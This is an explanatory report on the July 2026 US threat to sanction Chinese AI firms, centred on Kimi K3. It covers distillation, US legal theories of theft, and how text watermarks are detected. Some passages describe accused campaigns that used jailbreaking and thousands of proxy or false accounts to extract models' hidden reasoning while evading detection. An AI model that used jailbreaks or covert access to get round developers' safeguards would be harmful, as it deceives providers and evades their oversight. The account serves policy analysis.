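# The July 2026 US threat to sanction Chinese AI models, and Jensen Huang's case against it

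## Background: Kimi K3, open-weight models and distillation

On 21 July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox Business that Washington would examine Chinese AI models for stolen American technology and could sanction their makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A few hours later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, defended Chinese models in an interview that Axios published the next day as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models, and called the idea that a downloaded model gives Beijing a backdoor a "misconception". Both men were responding to Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had announced on 16 July and promised to let anyone download.

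### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which are called weights or parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour.

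Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their licensed partners run, and sell access to these closed models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, which makes those models open-weight. Politicians and reporters mostly call them "open-source", though some carry more restrictions than that term suggests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found a condition in K3's licence aimed at hosts, the companies that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. A host that, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it may use K3 commercially. This applies to large American hosts too. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First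 Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, describes the terms as a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive licence common in open-source software, but Willison notes that Moonshot has dropped that label.

An American firm can use a Chinese model in three ways. The easiest is the developer's API, a paid interface through which the firm's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. If the firm uses Moonshot's API to check unreleased source code, it sends that code to Moonshot in its prompts. The firm can read Moonshot's terms, but it cannot see what Moonshot stores or who else reads it. Moonshot can also change the model or end the service.

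If the firm uses an American host instead, the source code goes to the host, and Moonshot receives neither prompts nor answers unless the host passes them on. The firm then has to trust the host with its data and trust it to run the model faithfully. Hosts differ enough in how faithfully they run models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index in August to measure how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

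A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need to send data to anyone else. Hugging Face, the American company whose site distributes most open weights, did this in July while investigating a break-in to its systems. The safety filters on leading closed models had blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and used it to process more than 17,000 recorded events, so no sensitive data went to another company.

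That control requires a lot of hardware. Willison puts K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's B300, a top data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes six of them. Northflank, a cloud vendor with an interest in selling the alternative, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use. Few firms will run K3 themselves given those requirements, though many could run a smaller Chinese model. The weights are the same by all three routes, so a firm that keeps its data in-house still gets whatever training put into them, wanted or not.

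### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wants its student to write better code first assembles prompts, perhaps several hundred thousand programming problems, and sends them to the teacher. It then filters the answers so that the student learns only from the better ones. It can run each program and discard those that fail, along with duplicates and refusals. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining prompt-answer pairs, adjusting the weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote.

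Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the classic form in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities, the "soft labels", as well as from the correct answer. For a single prediction, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L = \alpha\,\tau^2\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q^{(1)}_y\big)$$

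where

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{u_j/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $i$ and $j$ index those tokens. The teacher's raw score for token $i$ is $u_i$ and the student's is $v_i$; the second line turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes both sets of probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more. The correct token is $y$, and $q^{(1)}_y$ is the student's probability for it at $\tau = 1$. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between copying the teacher and matching the correct answer. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the weights by a factor of about $\tau^2$, and multiplying by $\tau^2$ compensates for this. For a passage of text, the developer adds up $L$ over every position.

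For example, a teacher might give Canberra a 90% probability, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 1% as the next word after "The capital of Australia is". A student trained on these soft labels learns much more than one trained only on the word "Canberra", because the labels also show that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer and that unrelated words such as "banana" are implausible.

A closed API usually returns only the word. Some APIs also report probabilities for a handful of top tokens, but the full list stays with the developer, and so do the raw scores. An outsider is left with ordinary training on text:

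$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer, $n$ is the length of the answer, and $q$ is the probability the student gives to that token after the prompt and everything before it. This is less of a handicap than it looks. If the answers are random draws from the teacher's own probabilities, with no filtering, then $L_{\text{text}}$ is on average equal to the soft-label term at $\tau = 1$. Each answer is a noisy glimpse of a list that the teacher's owner can simply read off, and an outsider can make up for the noise by asking more. That is one reason why copying through an API takes volume (the other is the sheer range of tasks to cover), and volume is what US officials have in mind when they speak of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning covert, high-volume distillation of a rival's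 model.

Distillation is a routine technique. Laboratories use it to turn their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, and SiliconANGLE pointed out that many American companies have done so. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting the capabilities of its Claude models, but acknowledged that distillation can be a legitimate way to train models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The two sides dispute the use of someone else's model without permission.

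### What Moonshot released

Moonshot released K3 on its apps and API on 16 July, though some outlets give the date as the 17th. The model accepts both images and text, and its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 at 753 billion. K3 has 896 sub-networks, or "experts", but sends each token through only 16 of them. This reduces the computation needed, although all 896 must still be held in memory. In its launch post on the Kimi site, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best models that Anthropic and OpenAI sold to the public, but claimed that it beat every other model Moonshot had tested.

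Outside testers broadly agreed. On 17 July Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 on its Intelligence Index, an average over nine sets of tasks, and ranked it third. A companion post by Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model down, at 56. Uren found K3 second on the Vals AI index and first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building web pages. On a test of factual recall, K3 got more questions right than its predecessor, K2.6, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 51% compared with 39%.

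It is harder to judge how far this advanced open models. Uren cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, from the week of the launch, which put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The open models in that comparison dated from mid-April, so it did not include K3, whose scores suggest the gap had narrowed by the time the report came out.

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate the model's abilities, and that developers would have to wait until 27 July for the weights. Moonshot released the weights on that date and also published a technical report. When Bessent and Huang spoke six days before the release, the public could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service, so Huang's defence of downloaded models did not yet apply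 to K3.

By December K3 was no longer Moonshot's best model. The company announced its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October and released the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported an Intelligence Index score of 55 for the new model, fourth overall at the time, against 44 for K3. K3's score was lower than in July because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 59 to 47, in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. K3 trailed it by two points in July and by three on the newer scale.

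The fourth-place ranking dates from October, before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and a new Gemini from Google came out in November. Moonshot does worse on other measures. On Agent Arena, which scores models on how real users' tasks turn out, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a Chinese technology news report.

### What K3 costs

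Much of the alarm in July was about price. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the list prices of three models per million output tokens, the tokens a model writes. The costs for a company whose software generates 2 billion output tokens a month are as follows.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill for 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $100,000 |
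| Kimi K3 | $15 | $30,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $1,740 |

On these figures, K3 saves the company $70,000 a month against Fable 5 but still costs about 17 times as much as DeepSeek. But a company's bill also depends on how many tokens each model needs to finish the work. Artificial Analysis also measured the average cost of a task on its index. K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 ($1.80) and only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04). DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04.

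The saving could disappear on long office assignments. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. K3 had the second-best score, behind Fable 5, but averaged $10.57 and nearly an hour per task, making it more expensive than Opus 4.8. It wrote about 120,000 output tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at list price, about a sixth of the total. Most of the rest is presumably input, because the model took 83 turns per task and had to reread its growing record at each one. The table above compares only output prices, so it doesn't account for input costs or the number of tokens used.

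Publishing the weights did not start a price war either, at least at first. On 27 July Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. The model's size or its licence may explain that. Moonshot later cut the price by a third, to $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro.

### American companies that use Chinese models

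The best-documented case is Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. O'Brien reported in April that its maker, the San Francisco startup Anysphere, had recently acknowledged building its latest product on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's customers were buying from an American company, and some were presumably using a model derived from Moonshot's without having chosen a Chinese one. Anyone writing a rule about "using Chinese models" has to decide how to treat such products.

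Beyond Cursor, the evidence is thinner. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that US companies were increasingly turning to Chinese models to save money, and SiliconANGLE reported the same trend, saying that businesses find the models good enough for the price. Hugging Face had a different motive in its investigation, where the American models would not do the job. This evidence consists of cases and impressions, with no count of firms or share of spending. It is much stronger support for the claim that some American companies rely on Chinese models than for the claim that most are switching.

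Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions about three days after the launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The pause does not show that Americans in particular rushed to subscribe, because the demand came from everywhere and a shortage of computers at Moonshot would have had the same effect. Krywko sees the shortage as a reason to publish the weights, since other companies can then run K3 on their own computers.

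### The fall in chip stocks

Investors worried that if a cheap model that anyone could run was nearly as good as the best, American laboratories might not earn enough to pay for all the chips they were ordering. Axios reported that K3 had contributed to a sell-off of Nvidia and other chipmakers. Huang thought the market was wrong and expected cheap models to raise demand for chips.

Judging by the dates, K3 played a smaller part than that. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the usual measure, tracks 30 large chipmakers. It fell 4.29% on 16 July, the day of the launch, and closed more than 22% below its June high, according to *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article attributes the fall to, among other things, higher spending plans at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and a delay to Google's next Gemini model, and does not mention Kimi. Even if K3 had caused all of that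 day's drop, the index would already have been about 19% down before anyone outside Moonshot had tried the model.

The next day Nvidia lost another 2.21%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) mentions the K3 launch alongside the fall but does not call it the cause. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) attributes the slump to TSMC's plans, profit-taking after a long rise, and fear of higher interest rates.

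Worse days followed. On 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights, the index was down 5.02% during trading and Nvidia 4.03%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI硬件个股重挫* (2026). 金融界's *美股AI硬件个股继续回调 费城半导体指数下跌5%* (2026) shows the index down another 5% early the next day. It then rose 8.3% in two days. The index lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！* (2026) lists the spread of cheap open models as one cause, after doubts about how long the technology giants could keep spending. The index ended the month 23% below its June high, almost exactly where it had stood on the evening of the launch. K3 may well have deepened the fall in late July, but most of the decline from the June high came before the launch.

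### Events from 16 to 28 July 2026

- **16 July:** Moonshot announces Kimi K3 and opens it to users through its apps and API.
- **17 July:** Artificial Analysis ranks K3 third in the world, and chip stocks fall again.
- **20 July:** Moonshot stops taking new subscriptions; Axios reports that the Trump administration is considering a ban on Chinese open models, and officials later back away from the report.
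- **21 July:** Bessent raises the possibility of sanctions on Fox Business; Huang gives his interview to Axios in Fort Worth, Texas.
- **22 July:** Axios publishes the interview.
- **By 24 July:** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot by name of distilling American models on a large scale, and Bessent repeats the threat of sanctions, as Uren reports.
- **27 July:** Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report.
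- **28 July:** The chip index drops about 5% in early trading, after a similar fall the day before.

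## What Bessent threatened, and when distillation counts as theft

Bessent threatened Chinese developers on 21 July and again, in narrower terms, on 22 July. Both threats rely on the word "theft", which is hard to apply to distillation under American law.

### The interview and the post

On Fox Business on 21 July, Bessent said that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft". SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying that if officials saw "that overseas models are stealing from our great companies", then "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He also claimed to have evidence already, saying that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*), but he did not explain what he meant by a watermark.

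The next day he posted a more careful version on X. He wrote that open source was "not open season on American IP". If Chinese firms secretly distilled American models on an industrial scale, in attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", he warned, the government would put both sanctions and the Entity List "on the table" (quoted in AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). Bessent was now also speaking for the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List and uses it to restrict foreign companies' access to American technology.

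The post changed the target from "overseas models" to Chinese firms. Sanctions lists name people and organisations, so the Treasury could actually carry out a threat against firms. The post also set stricter conditions than the interview, in which any "stealing" would be enough. The distillation now had to be covert, be done on an industrial scale and amount to IP theft. A firm that used an American model openly, or only on a small scale, would seem to fall outside the threat even if it broke the American company's rules.

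What "cross the line" adds is less clear. Bessent may have meant that only some covert, industrial-scale campaigns amount to theft, in which case officials would have to show theft as well as secrecy and scale. Or he may have meant that secrecy and scale are enough to make distillation theft. He gave no test for deciding, and the difference matters because secrecy and scale are much easier to show than theft.

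### The accusation against Moonshot

On the same day as Bessent's post, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne. He alleged that the company had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between several methods of access to avoid detection. These details closely fit Bessent's conditions, since the platform would make the distillation industrial and the switching would make it covert.

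Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3, and researchers disagreed about whether there was enough time between the two models' releases for this to have happened (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture.

He separately alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand. That is a question of export control and doesn't depend on whether Moonshot ever prompted Claude. Stan (2026), in *White House*, writes that the conduct breached the American laboratories' terms of service as well as export rules, but this is the reporter's statement, not part of the quotation from Kratsios. The distinction matters because a breach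 of terms is probably the easiest wrong to prove here and also the furthest from theft.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made similar claims of intellectual property theft that week.

### What the White House had promised in April

None of this was new policy. On 23 April Kratsios had sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Asia Times quotes the memorandum's claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to escape detection and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". Jailbreaking means wording prompts so that a model ignores its developer's restrictions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal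 AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that the accusation could complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises the memorandum's four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies what it knew about the tactics and actors involved in distillation, help them coordinate with each other, work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping it, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

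Only the last of these could hurt a Chinese developer, and it is the most weakly worded. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article that favours sanctions, defends the vagueness on the grounds that a government free to decide whether to punish can offer restraint in exchange for better behaviour. The article also reports that on 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Three months later, Bessent's post made "explore a range of measures" more concrete by naming two, but it did not commit him to using either.

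### Where officials draw the line

On 22 July Kratsios also wrote on X that legitimate distillation, "used to create smaller, more efficient models", plays "a vital role" in open innovation. But he called it unacceptable to use "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal proprietary technology and undermine American research.

Axios reads these statements as treating small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development. On its reading, industrial-scale distillation counts as theft if the developer uses fraudulent accounts or evasive access, or violates an American company's terms.

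If a company opened one account in its own name, paid for an enormous number of answers and trained a rival model on them, Axios' summary would make that theft, because it violates the terms. Bessent's post would not, because although the distillation is large and unauthorised, it isn't covert. Nobody has said how many answers make a campaign "industrial". Kratsios's version depends on the developer's aim, which is hard to observe. Unauthorised distillation is also hard to detect. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told O'Brien that picking it out from the mass of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

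### What American law calls theft

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the accusations lacked "factual basis and legal justification" and applied "double standards", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the legal objection still deserves an answer.

The Treasury can act without a court verdict. Just Security explains that officials build sanctions and Entity List cases on undisclosed records that often include classified intelligence. But Bessent made theft a condition of his threat, so it is fair to ask what counts as theft.

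American courts have been wary of stretching the definition of theft. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a man who shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines had not transported stolen goods. It reasoned that infringing a copyright is different from stealing an object, because the owner still has the copyright afterwards. Distillation raises the same difficulty. Anthropic still has Claude after a rival trains on its answers, though it may have lost its lead.

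Whether distillation counts as theft therefore depends on several legal claims, each with its own requirements. The cases below are from related disputes over books, databases and websites, and none involved distilling one language model from another.

#### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a laboratory must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the other side copied original expression protected by that copyright. The laboratory would probably fail to show ownership. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author and refused it for a picture whose only listed author was a machine. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing a prompt does not normally give the user enough control over the result to count as its author, which would leave many of a model's answers without a copyright owner.

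If anyone owns part of an answer, for example because the model was polishing the user's own essay, it is the user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give the customer whatever rights the company has in the output. Anthropic's commercial terms have made this transfer conditional on the customer obeying them, so Anthropic could argue that a customer who broke them never received the rights. But the same clause transfers Anthropic's interest "if any", and if no copyright ever arose, Anthropic has nothing to withhold.

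Copyright is also hard to apply to what the student model learns. A laboratory that trains on 300,000 solved programming problems wants its model to be good at programming, but copyright covers the wording of a solution, and the statute expressly excludes methods and procedures. Training does copy the answers, which could infringe if anyone owned them. The developer would then plead fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

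Courts have split on how far that defence extends. The best precedent for an American laboratory is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), in which a Delaware judge rejected fair use. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing research tool, and the judge gave heavy weight to that competition. But human editors had written the summaries, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to sue on. Later that year, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. An American laboratory that sued over distillation would have to argue that training on its text is worse than training on other people's, which is presumably part of what Beijing means by double standards.

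#### Trade secrets

The word "theft" fits best in trade secret law, where Congress used it in the title of the criminal offence. A separate law in force since 2023 directs the President to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in significant theft of American trade secrets. If officials could treat distillation as trade secret theft, that law would give Bessent's threat a legal basis.

The owner must show that the information is valuable because others do not know it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the other side acquired or used it improperly. The federal definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation, which would cover false accounts, but excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product works by studying it.

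It is hard to identify a secret that distillation takes. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone it accepts as a customer, and the customer may publish them. Claude's weights and training methods are secret, but an outsider who sends prompts and collects answers gets neither.

A laboratory's best reply is that its answers taken together can be a secret even if no single answer is. *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between sellers of life insurance quotes, gives this some support. Compulife kept a valuable database of rates and let the public request single quotes for free. Its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation of a trade secret even if each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife.

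A database of rates has fixed contents, so a competitor with enough quotes can rebuild much of it. The analogy with distillation weakens here because a language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and no quantity of them adds up to its weights. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the April memorandum acknowledges that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals. A court would have to accept that a "capability", such as skill at long coding tasks, can be a secret even though the company sells output that demonstrates it.

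Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. Some developers hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or show only a summary, partly because the full text is so useful for training a rival. If a Chinese laboratory used a jailbreak to extract that text, the owner could point to specific information it had tried to keep private. So the memorandum's reference to jailbreaking may matter more in court than its reference to tens of thousands of accounts, though the accounts get more attention.

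#### Breach of terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their services to build competing models. To enforce these terms, a company must prove that the customer agreed to them, broke them and caused a loss that a court can measure. The first two are often easy to prove, because customers usually must accept the terms when they open an account.

The loss is harder to prove. If each answer to the 300,000 programming problems runs to 2,000 tokens, the total is 600 million tokens. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers cost $30,000, plus something for the prompts, and the customer has paid this in full. Anthropic's real complaint is that a competitor now has a better model, and it would have to show how many sales it lost because of those particular answers.

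Copyright law can also block the claim. Federal law overrides state contract claims that amount to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when that happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, even though nobody could own copyright in the listings. A different appeals court ruled the other way in 2022, in a case similar to Bessent's talk of watermarks. The lyrics site Genius had varied the apostrophes in its transcriptions to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and it found the same pattern in Google's search results. Genius lost because it did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms could not give it what was in effect a copyright in them. A watermark can therefore prove where a text came from without proving that copying it was illegal.

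An AI company could answer that it is forbidding the use of its model's answers to train a rival, not copying as such, and that might be enough. Even then, a contract binds only the parties to it, so it does not reach somebody who finds the answers elsewhere. The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, and in ordinary legal usage a breach is not theft.

#### Computer fraud and false identity

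The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, and the Court held that misusing information one is allowed to access is not a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account does not violate the Act by training a model on the answers.

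Access can become unauthorised once the owner has shut the customer out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept collecting data after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The company had also changed its IP addresses to get round a block. Kratsios claims that Moonshot switched between access methods to avoid detection, which would be similar. The comparison would be stronger if he could show that Anthropic had closed Moonshot's accounts and that Moonshot knowingly came back under other names. Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China, so it could also argue that Moonshot never had permission to use it.

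Using a false name may not by itself violate the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a judge in Washington found that researchers would not violate it by opening fictitious accounts on job sites, even though the sites' terms prohibited them. But conduct that isn't hacking can still breach a contract, as LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a firm that scraped LinkedIn members' profiles, shows. An appeals court thought in 2022 that scraping public pages was probably not hacking. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part because its contractors had created false identities, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

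Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by lying. They would not have to prove that anyone broke through a technical barrier. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that a person can commit wire fraud by lying to secure a deal, even without intending to leave the victim poorer, which would help prosecutors against a distiller who paid for every answer. But they would still have to convince a court that a model's answers, or the computing time used to produce them, are "property". The case would be much simpler if the accounts were paid for with stolen cards.

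### Four ways to train on a model's outputs

These claims give quite different results depending on how the developer got hold of the answers.

| What the developer does | Best claim against it | Main weakness | Officials' position in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory distils its own model | None | No wrong to complain of | Legitimate |
| A start-up breaks the terms from one paid account in its own name | Breach of contract | Loss is hard to prove; copyright law may override | Unclear, but probably tolerated if small |
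| A company uses thousands of false accounts and returns after bans | Computer fraud, wire fraud or breach of contract | Doubts about what counts as property; defendants out of reach | Theft |
| A developer trains on outputs that others have published | Usually none | No contract, no secret and doubtful copyright | Not addressed |

The start-up is breaking its contract, but the government may still tolerate what it is doing. Axios describes the tolerated category as "small-scale or authorized", which includes distillation that is small-scale and unauthorised. That may be sensible policy, since Washington has little reason to police every customer's terms of service. But it means the administration is not treating permission as the only test, although the lack of permission is what the AI companies complain about.

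The official position is strongest on the false accounts. AsiaOne reports that in February Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude and described hundreds of fraudulent accounts. If a court accepted those facts, Anthropic would have a good contract claim and possibly a computer fraud claim. But the wrong would lie mainly in the deception, which "IP theft" describes poorly. Copyright law would add almost nothing to the case, and trade secret law would support a claim only if the accounts yielded material that Anthropic had kept hidden. "Fraud" would be more accurate, and it is a serious enough accusation that officials would lose little by using it.

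Suing or prosecuting is harder when the defendant and its money are in Beijing. A Chinese court may well decline to enforce an American judgment, and China does not extradite its citizens. That is the best reason for using sanctions here, and it applies whether or not the conduct counts as theft.

Washington's case is weakest when a developer trains on published outputs. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and in public datasets, so a developer that gathers text from the web will collect some of them, even unintentionally. It has not signed a contract with the model's owner or accessed the owner's computers. A developer that knowingly bought stolen logs of hidden reasoning could still be liable, because trade secret law covers people who know that their supplier acquired the material improperly. Collecting ordinary web text does not create that liability. Traces of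 Claude in a Chinese model are therefore not enough to show that the Chinese developer broke the law, because they might have come from a public webpage rather than fraudulent accounts.

The day before Kratsios signed the April memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would avoid some of these difficulties. It would define "model extraction attacks" separately and allow sanctions against foreign companies that carry them out. According to O'Brien, the bill targets anyone who extracts "key technical features" of closed American models. If it passed, officials would not need to show that distillation violates copyright or trade secret law, but they would have to decide what counts as a key technical feature, which might be no easier.

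### Huang's view

In his interview with Axios, Huang treated learning from other sources as fundamental to intelligence, but he thought someone who breaks a contract or violates privacy in doing so should still face consequences.

The first half of this is an analogy, and American judges have already disagreed about it. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared authors' complaints about AI training to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing works. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person can use a model to produce large amounts of competing text very quickly. His objection applies to distillation too, since a distilled model can serve millions of customers within weeks, while a student takes years to learn and becomes one more worker.

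The second half fits the law fairly well. It treats breaking a promise or invading privacy as wrong, but not learning itself. In the cases above, it would clear the laboratory that distils its own model and most developers that train on published text. It would hold the start-up to its contract and find serious fault with the company that used thousands of false accounts. That is close to the official position as Kratsios wrote it, though Huang is arguably stricter about the start-up. He and the administration differ more over the remedy. A breach of contract normally leads to a lawsuit or a closed account, whereas Bessent was talking about sanctions, which would also affect customers who had broken no agreement.

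At a House hearing in September, Bessent said that Chinese firms distil American closed models and argued that the United States needed more open-source models of its own, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *美财长放话*, reports that he also called distillation just a polite scientific word for stealing. He was speaking of Chinese models trained on American ones, but unlike in his July post, he did not mention secrecy or scale, the conditions that had separated the distillation he threatened to punish from the kind Kratsios had praised. China's embassy replied that AI developers worldwide, including American companies, distil models. That is true, but it does not excuse anyone who opened accounts under false names.

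## Watermarks and other evidence that American models were copied

Bessent said on 21 July that officials were "finding watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* quotes him as saying next that officials would "be looking at that in the coming days or week", so they may not have had the evidence yet. No official appears to have explained since then what he meant by "watermarks". Bessent didn't mention them in his post the next day, and Kratsios based his accusation against Moonshot on how the company got access to American models.

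An engineer would take "watermark" to mean a statistical pattern that a company deliberately puts into its model's text. Bessent could also have meant a faint copy of that pattern in a second model trained on the text. Or he may have been speaking loosely about Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, or whose writing style and mistakes resemble those of American models. These would be very different findings, and some have innocent explanations.

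### Testing text for a watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word (strictly, each token), the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to mark part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green". It then adds a small bonus to the raw score of every green word. If the green words had a combined chance of 25%, a bonus of 0.69 doubles their odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises their combined chance to 40%. The green list changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing.

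Anyone with the key can work out the lists again and count the green words. The test compares the count with what chance would give:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of words, $G$ is how many of them are green, and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. In 200 words of ordinary text with $\gamma = 0.25$, chance gives 50 green words on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$. Finding 80 gives $z = 30/6.1 \approx 4.9$. Ordinary text would reach 80 only about twice in a million passages.

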